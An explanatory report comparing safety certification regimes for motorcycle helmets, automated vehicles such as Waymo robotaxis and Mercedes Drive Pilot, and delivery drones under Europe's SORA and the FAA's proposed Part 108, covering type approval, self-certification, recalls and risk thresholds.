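# Diverging safety certification for drones, automated vehicles, medical AI and AI models

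## What safety certification is and where two regimes can differ

Safety certification is the process by which a country or group of countries decides whether a product is safe enough to use. Cars, aircraft, medicines and electrical plugs all go through it. A certification regime consists of the rules, the bodies that apply them and the procedures they follow. Because regimes differ, the same product can be lawful in one market and unlawful in another. This problem now also affects drones, automated vehicles and AI-based medical software, which act with little human control. Since 2023, several governments have also begun to test general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, for dangerous capabilities.

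The vocabulary of certification is older than any of these products, and a motorcycle helmet is enough to explain it.

### The vocabulary, on one helmet

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or test methods. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, whereas a regulation is compulsory. A voluntary standard can become the basis of a regulation. In 1971 the American National Standards Institute, a private body, issued a voluntary standard for helmets. Two years later the United States government drew on it for most of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 218. Despite its name, Standard 218 is a regulation, and every helmet sold in the country for road use must meet it.

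*Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Test Procedures* (Bendig and Wietholter, 2026) describes the three tests in that rule. In the first, a laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head and drops it onto an anvil twice, hitting the same spot each time, at 6 metres per second if the anvil is flat. The head's acceleration must never exceed 400 g (400 times the acceleration of gravity). In the second, a 3-kilogram striker falls 3 metres onto the shell and must not touch the head. In the third, the chin strap must hold a load of 136 kilograms without coming apart or slipping by more than 25 millimetres.

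Conformity assessment means checking, by test, audit or document review, that a product meets requirements like these. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for the field (ISO, 2020) covers testing, inspection and several forms of certification. The maker, the buyer or an independent laboratory can do the checking. In accreditation, a recognised body examines the laboratory and attests that it is competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this in Britain.

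Type approval means that an authority approves a design before the maker sells the product. Helmets go through it in the countries that apply the United Nations' *Regulation No. 22* (2002). The maker sends the national authority full-scale drawings, a technical specification and sample helmets in different sizes. A designated laboratory, the "technical service", tests the samples and keeps one for reference. Before granting approval, the authority must also verify that the factory has satisfactory arrangements for keeping production in line with the samples. Each approved helmet carries a circled E beside a number for the approving country (1 is Germany, 11 the United Kingdom, 43 Japan), and the authority notifies the other participating countries of every approval, refusal and withdrawal. GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle rules, counted 47 parties applying the regulation when its current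 version came to a vote in June 2020.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that the helmet complies and puts it on sale, and the authority checks afterwards. In the United States, that authority is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a reply to a Californian group called Bikers of Lesser Tolerance, NHTSA explained that it does not approve vehicles or equipment, and that it tests a sample of products for compliance each year. NHTSA also says that its compliance office issues no approval stickers or certificates and has run its testing programme since 1968.

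Post-market surveillance is the monitoring of a product in use, with powers to demand fixes or recalls. Under self-certification it is the regulator's main safeguard, because no official examines a helmet before it reaches a shop. NHTSA's contract laboratory tests helmets from retailers, so any helmet that fails is already on the market, one of the complaints in Ultimate Motorcycling's *NHTSA Helmet Regulation Is A Failure* (2023). Sample testing can also miss defects. Bendig and Wietholter chose six helmet models for their study partly because they had passed NHTSA's compliance tests. Two of the six have since been recalled: the Bilt Vertex in January 2023, over its strap system and resistance to penetration, and the Scorpion EXO Covert X in June 2024, over its strap system. When the researchers ran a slightly modified version of the federal test, the Scorpion's straps separated four times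 out of five.

### Four questions

Two regimes can differ in who decides whether a product is safe enough, whether that decision comes before or after sale, how much risk they allow, and what evidence they require.

Helmet rules differ in who decides whether a helmet complies and when. Under the UN regulation, a public authority decides before sale, based on a laboratory's tests. In the United States, the maker decides, and NHTSA can overrule it once the helmet is on sale. Approval before sale is commonly paired with a decision by a public authority, but it doesn't require one, because the authority can delegate the decision to a private certifier and still require it before the first sale. The UN regulation also provides for routine tests on production batches after approval, and for penalties when helmets stop matching the approved type.

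A regime's numerical limits alone don't show how much risk it allows. Suppose the head inside a helmet reaches 350 g in both the American and UN drop tests. The helmet passes the American limit of 400 g but fails the limit of 275 g in the 2002 text of the UN regulation. The UN test is also faster, at 7.5 metres per second against 6. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram hits with about 56 per cent more energy in the UN test ((7.5 / 6)² ≈ 1.56). On those figures the UN regulation is much stricter. But the American laboratory strikes the same spot twice and the UN laboratory strikes it once, and padding that crushes well on the first blow may absorb little of the second. A maker could therefore design a helmet to pass either test while failing the other. Determining which test protects riders better requires crash data.

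The two helmet regimes differ most in the evidence they require. The UN route requires a report from a laboratory that has tested actual samples. An American maker needs only a reasonable basis for its declaration, which can be engineering analysis, physical testing or computer simulation, according to SEMA, a trade association for makers of car parts and accessories. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures in its standards govern the agency's own compliance testing. A maker does not have to design a vehicle so that those procedures will work on it.

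Some products have no settled test, so the evidence for them may take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft UN regulation on automated driving that a working party approved in January 2026. The draft requires a maker to argue from track tests, road tests and simulation that its system is free from unreasonable risk, and it sets no numerical pass mark. Two laboratories that drop the same helmet should get roughly the same number, but two officials applying identical rules can reach different verdicts on the same safety case, so regimes can differ even when their rules match.

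A regime can change its answer to one of the four questions without changing the others. The United States could copy every limit in the UN helmet regulation and still leave certification to makers, in which case an E mark alone would still not make a helmet lawful there. Two regimes diverge when meeting one does not by itself satisfy the other, and a difference on any one of the four questions can be enough.

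### Products that change after approval

Type approval assumes that the product on sale matches the one the authority examined. This is easy to check for a helmet. Under the UN regulation, helmets that differ in the materials or dimensions of the shell, strap or protective padding are different types, and each type needs its own approval. Problems arise only in marginal cases, such as when riders attach cameras or headsets to the shell. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2021 amendment clarified that type approval does not cover changes that customers make.

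Software breaks the central assumption of certification, that an approved product stays the same. Overnight, a manufacturer can remotely change every unit it has already sold, and the change may determine whether the product is safe. An authority can require new approval for each change, but this delays fixes as well as harmful changes.

Two regimes that approve the same product under the same limits can still diverge if they handle updates differently. In a simple example, a maker releases an update every month. Country A lets each update take effect at once. Country B reviews one update at a time, taking three months over each, and the maker always submits its newest version. When B approves a version, its users are three versions behind users in A, and by the day before the next approval they are five behind, so the two countries never run the same software again. Users in B wait at least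 three months for a safety fix, but B also has three months to catch a dangerous error before an update reaches them.

An alternative is to certify the maker's way of working as well as the product. The draft UN regulation on automated driving goes in this direction. According to Sidley, it would require makers to run a safety management system covering development, production and use, submit to periodic independent audits, monitor their vehicles on the road, and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. This approach moves much of the safety decision from before sale to after it, even in countries that use type approval. It also demands more of the authorities, who must assess an organisation over years rather than only test a product.

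### Justified and accidental divergence

Some differences between regimes exist for good reasons. Countries that drive on the left need different headlamps from those that drive on the right, and warnings must be in a language that users read. Countries also differ in their attitudes to risk and in the money they have to reduce it. Suppose two governments agree that a tougher helmet test would add $20 to the price of a helmet and save one life for every 100,000 helmets sold, which is $2 million per life saved. A government willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death will adopt the test, and one that can afford only $1 million will not, so the two can reach different decisions without either making an error.

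Other differences are left over from history. The American motorcycle helmet rule is an example. Bendig and Wietholter report that its tests have stayed essentially unchanged since 1973, while the UN regulation has reached its sixth series of amendments. The American rule doesn't test whether the chin bar absorbs an impact or whether a visor resists penetration. It limits how far rigid parts may stick out from the shell but has no procedure for checking what those parts do when the helmet slides along a road. It also specifies its own dummy heads in three sizes, while current American bicycle-helmet standards use heads in six sizes. These gaps don't reflect a belief that American riders or roads are different. NHTSA has been studying the missing tests, several of them taken from foreign standards, and found that they are workable and generally repeatable.

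The two kinds of divergence are not always easy to tell apart. A gap that began by accident gains defenders because laboratories have bought the equipment and makers have tuned their designs to it. The law can also keep a gap in place. Federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, Sidley notes, which makes a flexible rule built on safety cases awkward to adopt, whatever its merits. Regulators also tend to regard their own rules as the carefully considered ones. To tell the two kinds apart, one can ask whether the authority would write the same requirement today if it started from nothing, and whether the local condition it cites is relevant to that requirement. Wet roads, for example, may justify a different tyre test but not a different paperwork format.

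The reason two regimes differ determines which remedy makes sense. Where the difference is accidental, the countries can adopt one rule, or accept each other's, and lose little beyond the cost of switching. Where it reflects physical conditions, a single rule will be wrong somewhere, though the countries can still share test methods and data. Differences in values are the hardest to resolve, because a common rule requires one side to give up the level of protection it chose, and accepting the other side's certificates means accepting its tolerance for risk. Removing a divergence can therefore leave people less safe. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, Howell and Ifayemi's comparison of eight policy frameworks for AI models, similarly argues that some differences between countries' documentation requirements are legitimate and that alignment should not settle on the lowest common denominator.

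### What the WTO agreement requires

International trade law already makes a similar distinction. The text in the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (2021) has been in force since 1995 and binds every member. It lets members protect safety at the level they consider appropriate, so long as their regulations restrict trade no more than that purpose requires.

Where a relevant international standard exists, a member must use it as a basis for its own regulation, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve the member's legitimate aims. The agreement gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples. A safety regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complaining member can rebut this presumption.

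Members have weaker duties to accept each other's regulations and conformity assessments. A member must give "positive consideration" to treating another member's regulations as equivalent to its own, even if they differ, provided it is satisfied that they adequately fulfil its own objectives. It must also accept the results of other members' conformity assessment "whenever possible", provided it is satisfied that the foreign procedures give as much assurance as its own. Accreditation can help, because a foreign laboratory's verified compliance with international guides counts as an indication of competence. The agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. In each case the importing country judges whether it is satisfied, so its regulator can give a request positive consideration and still refuse it.

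The agreement also covers only goods. Companies usually sell access to an AI model as a service over a network, and such services fall under a separate WTO treaty with looser rules on technical standards.

Regimes that remain different may cause fragmentation, in which different products, versions or features are available in different places. Firms may instead use regulatory arbitrage, choosing to test, certify or launch where the rules are easier to meet. Alternatively, regimes may converge through harmonisation, in which jurisdictions adopt the same technical requirements, or through mutual recognition, in which they keep their own requirements but accept each other's test results, certificates or rules.

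## Automated vehicles and the question of who certifies

Car rules follow the same split as helmet rules. The United States relies on self-certification, and the European Union requires type approval. Automated driving complicates this because software now does the job of a licensed driver. With driver assistance, a human must supervise at all times, whereas an automated driving system does the whole driving task while engaged. A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, may have nobody at the wheel.

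Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi fleet. Many of its cars are electric Jaguars that it equips with cameras, radar, laser scanners and its own software.

### One car in the United States

Jaguar certifies that the base car Waymo uses meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the binding rules on brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment. These standards do not cover the driving software, and the United States had no federal regulation on automated driving when Sidley reviewed the law in early 2026. Waymo therefore needs no federal approval for the software.

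The Jaguar also needs no exemption, because it keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Several federal standards assume a human driver, so a car without manual controls may fail them. The usual exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles per maker in any twelve months. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built a vehicle with no steering wheel and declared that it met the standards. NHTSA investigated that declaration and closed the case in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas the next month, offering free rides.

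Once cars are on the road, NHTSA relies on reports. A standing order from 2021 requires operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes, including minor ones that would never reach a police database. A company that finds a safety defect must also tell NHTSA and fix it free of charge. A flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety counts as a defect even if it breaches no standard, so NHTSA can act on software that no standard covers. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update to cars that the company owns.

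States grant automated vehicles permission to drive on public roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. An applicant must define the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which it is meant to work, and certify that the car can drive itself under those conditions. The applicant must also show $5 million in insurance or an equivalent and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. The DMV relies mainly on the company's documents. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023, it let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

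In the United States, the maker certifies the vehicle, but California must also approve the service before it starts. Other states have demanded less. Arizona has relied largely on companies' own statements, and Texas did not pass a law requiring state authorisation until 2025. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that reached Congress in February 2026, aims to replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley.

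### The same car in the European Union

In the EU the maker applies to one national authority, such as RDW in the Netherlands, which issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and their components. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of driverless cars. The application describes the system, its operational design domain and the hazards the maker has identified. The authority audits the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks, and a technical service tests the car on a track and on public roads. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that the other member states accept.

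The certificate covers the vehicle, not the service. National and local authorities still decide where driverless cars may operate. Germany, for example, requires separate approval of each operating area. Operators in both the EU and California need a local permit, but in the EU an official must first examine the driving software.

The regulation also limits numbers. Since 2022, driverless vehicles have entered the EU market under a small-series scheme that allows no more than 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type across the Union each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the first exception, for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. A companion amendment on EUR-Lex brings valet parking into the ordinary approval system, which allows unlimited production. Robotaxis remain under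 the cap. Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars in November 2026 would have needed three years' allowance for a single type.

A cap on vehicle numbers can deter a company well before the company reaches it. Suppose approval, mapping and local testing cost €45 million for one vehicle type. That is €30,000 per car when spread over 1,500 cars, but €3,000 per car over 15,000.

The valet-parking rules also show that type approval leaves many decisions to the maker. In one test, the technical service places an object in the car's path, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop before hitting it. The maker specifies the size of the object, which represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The maker also selects the relevant scenarios. The authority sets the criteria for passing and may demand extra tests, so the outcome depends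 on how demanding its staff are.

### Mercedes Drive Pilot under both systems

Type approval has not always been the slower route. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. Its original version applied at up to 60 kilometres per hour on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. The driver may look away but must take over on request, normally with at least ten seconds' warning. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself. An amendment in force since 2023 raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed lane changes. Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the texts adopted in June 2026, extends UN approval to automated driving systems in general.

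Regulation 157 puts numbers on the driving itself, which no American federal standard does. Suppose another car cuts in ahead at a lower speed. The system must avoid a collision if, at the moment of the cut-in, the time left before impact exceeds

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars. Braking at 6 m/s² removes a speed difference v over a distance of v² / (2 × 6), and at closing speed v that distance corresponds to a time of v / (2 × 6). The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the brakes to build up force. If the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and the other at 24, v is 10 metres per second and the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, a gap of nearly 12 metres. If the gap is smaller, the regulation accepts that a collision may be unavoidable. The duty also applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72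 seconds beforehand.

Mercedes-Benz built Drive Pilot to this rule. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved it in December 2021, and customers could order it from May 2022. In the United States, Mercedes had no federal approval to seek. In January 2023, Nevada accepted the company's certification that the system met state law. That June, California's DMV issued a permit for use on certain highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour. The product reached German buyers more than a year before American ones, but this is weak evidence about which regime is faster, since a German company had reason to start at home.

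In December 2024 the German authority raised Drive Pilot's approved top speed to 95 kilometres per hour. But the revised S-Class of January 2026 came without the system, and Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, attributed this to weak demand and high costs. Mercedes turned to a driver-assistance system that works on city streets but leaves the human responsible. Drive Pilot had met the requirements of both regimes, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about either.

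### Where robotaxis carry passengers in late 2026

By June 2026 driverless taxis were running in more than two dozen cities across China and the United States, according to China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026). In November Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and in 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Both articles list the same five places where its cars had used freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Fortune reported in November that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

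China requires government approval before a car model goes on sale, and city governments control robotaxi services. A company typically tests with a safety operator, then without one, and then gets a permit to charge fares, often district by district. Baidu, whose Apollo Go service is among the largest, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid services in several large cities.

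Europe has far fewer automated vehicle services. In April 2026, Uber launched a commercial service in Zagreb with Pony.ai. Most other projects were trials, including ones involving WeRide in Madrid and Momenta in Munich. Apollo Go planned to join tests in London. In June, 17 European countries signed a declaration on a common framework for cross-border testing, which China Daily described as seven years behind schedule.

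### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published more safety data than any other robotaxi operator. Its analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares the company's crashes, taken from federally required reports, with police records of crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles in the same cities. Because human crash rates vary by neighbourhood, the analysis gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

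| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Overall, Waymo had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than the benchmark, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58). Waymo's rate varies little between cities, while the human rate varies more than threefold, so the estimated benefit in any one city depends heavily on how well the benchmark describes human drivers there.

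Waymo raises the human benchmark because nearly a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage to about 74 per cent, which is still large.

Waymo produced this analysis of its own cars, but the federal crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, made a separate comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and period, and found a 68 per cent lower rate of crashes that drivers must report to the police. The rate was 76 per cent lower than for humans in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San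 Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes alone the reduction was 81 per cent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

Both comparisons have gaps. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare to compare, because the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles would mean roughly three over Waymo's whole distance. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so it cannot show whether the cars are safer than people there. The IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for other robotaxi companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reported that they concluded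 federal monitoring is inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars. The missing mileage data weakens the post-market surveillance on which the federal system depends.

### The freeway suspension and recalls

Waymo's most serious regulatory trouble in 2026 came from freeway driving, which the crash analysis leaves out. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins in April with six events in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

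The problem came back about three months later. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In one case that California's DMV cited, three robotaxis entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another, a Waymo appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department explained that these incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions after the May events (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The order applied only in California, but Waymo then withdrew its freeway service in every other market. The company said no collision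 or injury occurred in the California incidents (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026).

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for this problem on 6 November.

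NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, and most of the violations under review came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

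After-the-fact control worked well here in some respects. The incidents became known, the state acted within days, and the company could take every car off the freeway at once because it owned its whole fleet, whereas a helmet maker cannot withdraw helmets it has sold in the same way. The weak point was the return to service in June. NHTSA does not have to approve a remedy before its release, so construction workers bore the risk that the new software would fail. The recall report also gives no freeway mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate of such errors per mile.

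California has since moved towards requiring advance approval for freeway driving. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones and emergency vehicles. EU type approval would have required tests before the first freeway trip, but a car can pass several staged road closures and still misread an unusual arrangement of cones.

### Whether self-certification put the United States ahead

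The case for self-certification is that it makes deployment easier. Waymo could put its software on the road without federal approval and expand without a federal limit on numbers because its cars kept their steering wheels, while European companies needed a certificate for the driving system and could register only 1,500 vehicles of a type each year.

China is the clearest evidence against this explanation, since it approves car models in advance and also has large driverless services. Self-certification also explains less of the American record than it first seems to. Federal law left the driving software unregulated, so there was no standard against which a maker could certify it. If Congress passed a detailed standard for automated driving and let makers certify themselves against it, Waymo would lose much of its freedom even though self-certification remained. The same federal rules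 apply in all fifty states, yet Waymo operates in only about 15 metropolitan areas.

Money and engineering explain more of Europe's delay. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round, a sum that no European robotaxi company has approached. American and Chinese companies could afford years of losses while they mapped cities and ran large test fleets. Phoenix's wide, regular streets and dry weather also suited early systems, while many European cities have narrow old streets. Hervé de Tréglodé, an expert, told China Daily that Europe's delay was partly due to its well-developed public transport, which reduces the demand for taxis.

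He also blamed rules that require a safety driver on board. Permission to operate may matter more than how a car gets its certificate. Chinese city governments opened districts to robotaxis and widened them in stages. In California, the state approved Waymo's service in 2023 over the objections of San Francisco's officials, who had no veto. In Europe, a certified vehicle may still have to wait for national or local permission. Pony.ai and WeRide are now arriving in Europe with capital and working technology from China, so if their services there stay small, the cause is more likely to be local permission, the cap or weak demand than a lack of engineering.

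## Drones and the question of how much risk is allowed

American and European car rules differ over who certifies the vehicle, but in aviation the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both approve airliner designs before anyone may sell them. That process takes years, and neither agency wants to repeat it for every drone weighing a few kilograms with nobody on board. Each has therefore had to decide how much risk a drone flight may pose to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and what to require at each level of risk.

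The hard cases are flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the drone is too far away for its pilot to see. Parcel delivery and pipeline inspection depend on these flights.

### Europe's method

EU law sorts drone flights into three categories. Flights in the open category need no prior permission, but the drone must weigh under 25 kilograms and stay within sight and below 120 metres. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, including those that carry people, and its rules are close to those for crewed aircraft. Flights between these two fall into the specific category, and their operators need an authorisation from a national aviation authority.

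To get one, most operators complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators that includes the FAA, published the current version, 2.5 (JARUS, 2024). EASA adopted it in 2025, according to McNabb's *Beyond Part 108* (2026).

The operator first assesses ground risk, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people beneath it. The scores below come from CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, a training page that also covers larger aircraft.

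| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each extra point stands for roughly ten times the harm from a crash. Moving down a row multiplies the number of people by ten, and moving one column to the right multiplies the critical area by ten. The critical area is the patch of ground where a falling drone would probably kill a standing person. EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* puts it at 8 square metres for a drone up to 1 metre across, 80 for one up to 3 metres and 800 for one up to 8 metres. EASA concedes that these values may be too conservative for some uses.

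Operators can lower the score by one point if the drone is too light to break through the roof of an ordinary house, because most people are indoors most of the time. A parachute that reliably softens the impact can lower it by more.

The operator then assigns air risk, the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, to one of four classes from a (almost none) to d (busy airspace). Ground and air risk together determine a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from I to VI. Each level has safety objectives covering the drone's design, maintenance and crew training, and higher levels require stronger proof. At SAIL IV, EASA checks the design and issues a verification report. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, the same kind of approval an airliner gets.

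SORA bases its levels on a target of at most one death on the ground per million flight hours. Under SORA, SAIL IV means that the operator is expected to lose control of the drone no more than about once in 10,000 hours, and SAIL V no more than about once in 100,000.

### America's method

The FAA's main drone rule, Part 107, dates from 2016 and covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) that stay within the pilot's sight. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency's explanation that Part 107 manages risk mainly through the pilot's knowledge of the regulations, and much less through the reliability of the drone.

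For flights over people, the rule does depend on the drone itself. FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) created four categories, the first three of which depend on the risk of injury to people below. A category 2 drone, for example, must not hit a person harder than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds (15 joules). This limits the severity of a crash, regardless of its probability. SORA multiplies the probability by the harm, so a European operator can compensate for a drone's extra weight with greater reliability.

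A Part 107 pilot who wants to fly a drone out of sight must ask the FAA for a waiver. The agency grants these case by case, and Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes a pipeline operator managing 20 of them. Delivery companies have mostly used Part 135 instead, which the FAA wrote for small airlines.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108 to replace this patchwork. A company would apply for a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a permit for package delivery would allow drones of up to 55 pounds and a fleet of up to 100. A certificate would allow more, but the company would need a safety management system, an approved training programme and closer FAA oversight. Both would limit drones to 400 feet and 87 knots.

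The drone would need no type certificate. Industry bodies would write design and testing standards, the FAA would accept the ones it found adequate, and the maker would declare that its drone met them. This resembles US self-certification for cars, except that the FAA would also review the declaration and approve each area of operation. Responsibility would move from the pilot to the company. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* confirms that the people supervising flights would not need a pilot's certificate.

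Part 108 is still a proposal. An executive order had called for a final rule by April 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. Meanwhile, the FAA has extended its trials, which have room for up to eight new participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026).

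### One drone over one suburb

For example, a delivery drone might measure 1.5 metres across, weigh 7 kilograms, fly at up to 30 metres per second and serve a suburb with 1,500 people per square kilometre.

The SORA ground score is 6, but it drops to 5 because the drone would not break through a roof. Low airspace over a built-up area, away from airports, normally falls in air-risk class c. A ground score of 5 with class c gives SAIL IV, and the operator needs EASA's verification of the design.

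With 0.0015 people per square metre and a critical area of 80 square metres, a crash would kill roughly 0.12 people on average if everyone were outdoors. Keeping deaths to one per million hours then allows at most one crash in about 120,000 hours. If roofs protect nine people in ten, the same target allows one crash in about 12,000 hours, which is close to the rate expected at SAIL IV.

The proposed Part 108 would categorize drone flights by how many people gather near the route. According to Pilot Institute, Category 3 begins within a mile of a group of 25 people, and Category 4 within half a mile of a group of 100. The FAA expects most permitted deliveries to go to housing developments and areas of single-family homes, which fall within Category 3, according to Supply Chain Dive. The operator would need a permit, and the manufacturer would declare compliance.

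Small changes to the example move the two outcomes in different directions.

| Change to the example | SORA 2.5 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| None | SAIL IV, EASA verifies the design | Permit, maker declares compliance |
| Top speed rises to 40 m/s | SAIL V, type certificate | Permit |
| Drone shrinks to 0.9 m and 20 m/s | SAIL IV, because air risk now sets the level | Permit |
| Route passes a block with 100 residents | SAIL IV, if density stays under 5,000 | Certificate |
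| Fleet grows from 100 drones to 101 | SAIL IV | Certificate |

A faster drone can cross a regulatory threshold in Europe because a harder impact endangers more ground. In America, nothing changes as long as the drone stays under the 87-knot cap (45 metres per second). Adding a 101st drone to a fleet matters only in America, where the permit limits fleet size and therefore the total harm that a lightly reviewed company can do. Europe's SORA limits risk per flight hour, so a company that doubles its fleet doubles the expected number of deaths without needing a higher level of assurance. Neither approach is plainly safer. The per-hour limit better protects a resident under a single route, while the fleet cap better protects the public when flights multiply.

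SORA and Part 108 differ most on how drones avoid other aircraft. In class c, SORA calls for the drone's detection and avoidance to remove about two thirds of the remaining collision risk, whether or not the other aircraft broadcasts its position. Under Part 108, the drone over this suburb would only have to detect aircraft that broadcast. Away from airports, busy airspace and the densest city centres, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to give way to the drone, though its pilot could hardly see a drone of that size.

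*Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises the FAA for relying largely on population density to decide when drones must detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Crop dusters fly low over empty fields, so a rule based on population can ease the duty where collisions are likely. SORA scores ground risk and air risk separately, which answers much of the objection, but it too places low-level flight over towns in a higher air-risk class than flight over countryside. Drone makers, by contrast, say that detecting aircraft that do not broadcast is technically unrealistic even where the FAA would require it, and they want more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters. Private pilots reply that many older aircraft cannot reasonably take the equipment. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and Ryan reports that congressional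 auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

### Passenger air taxis

Neither SORA nor Part 108 can be used to approve passenger flights. Electric air taxis that take off vertically need a full type certificate, and the certification rules express the allowed risk as a failure probability.

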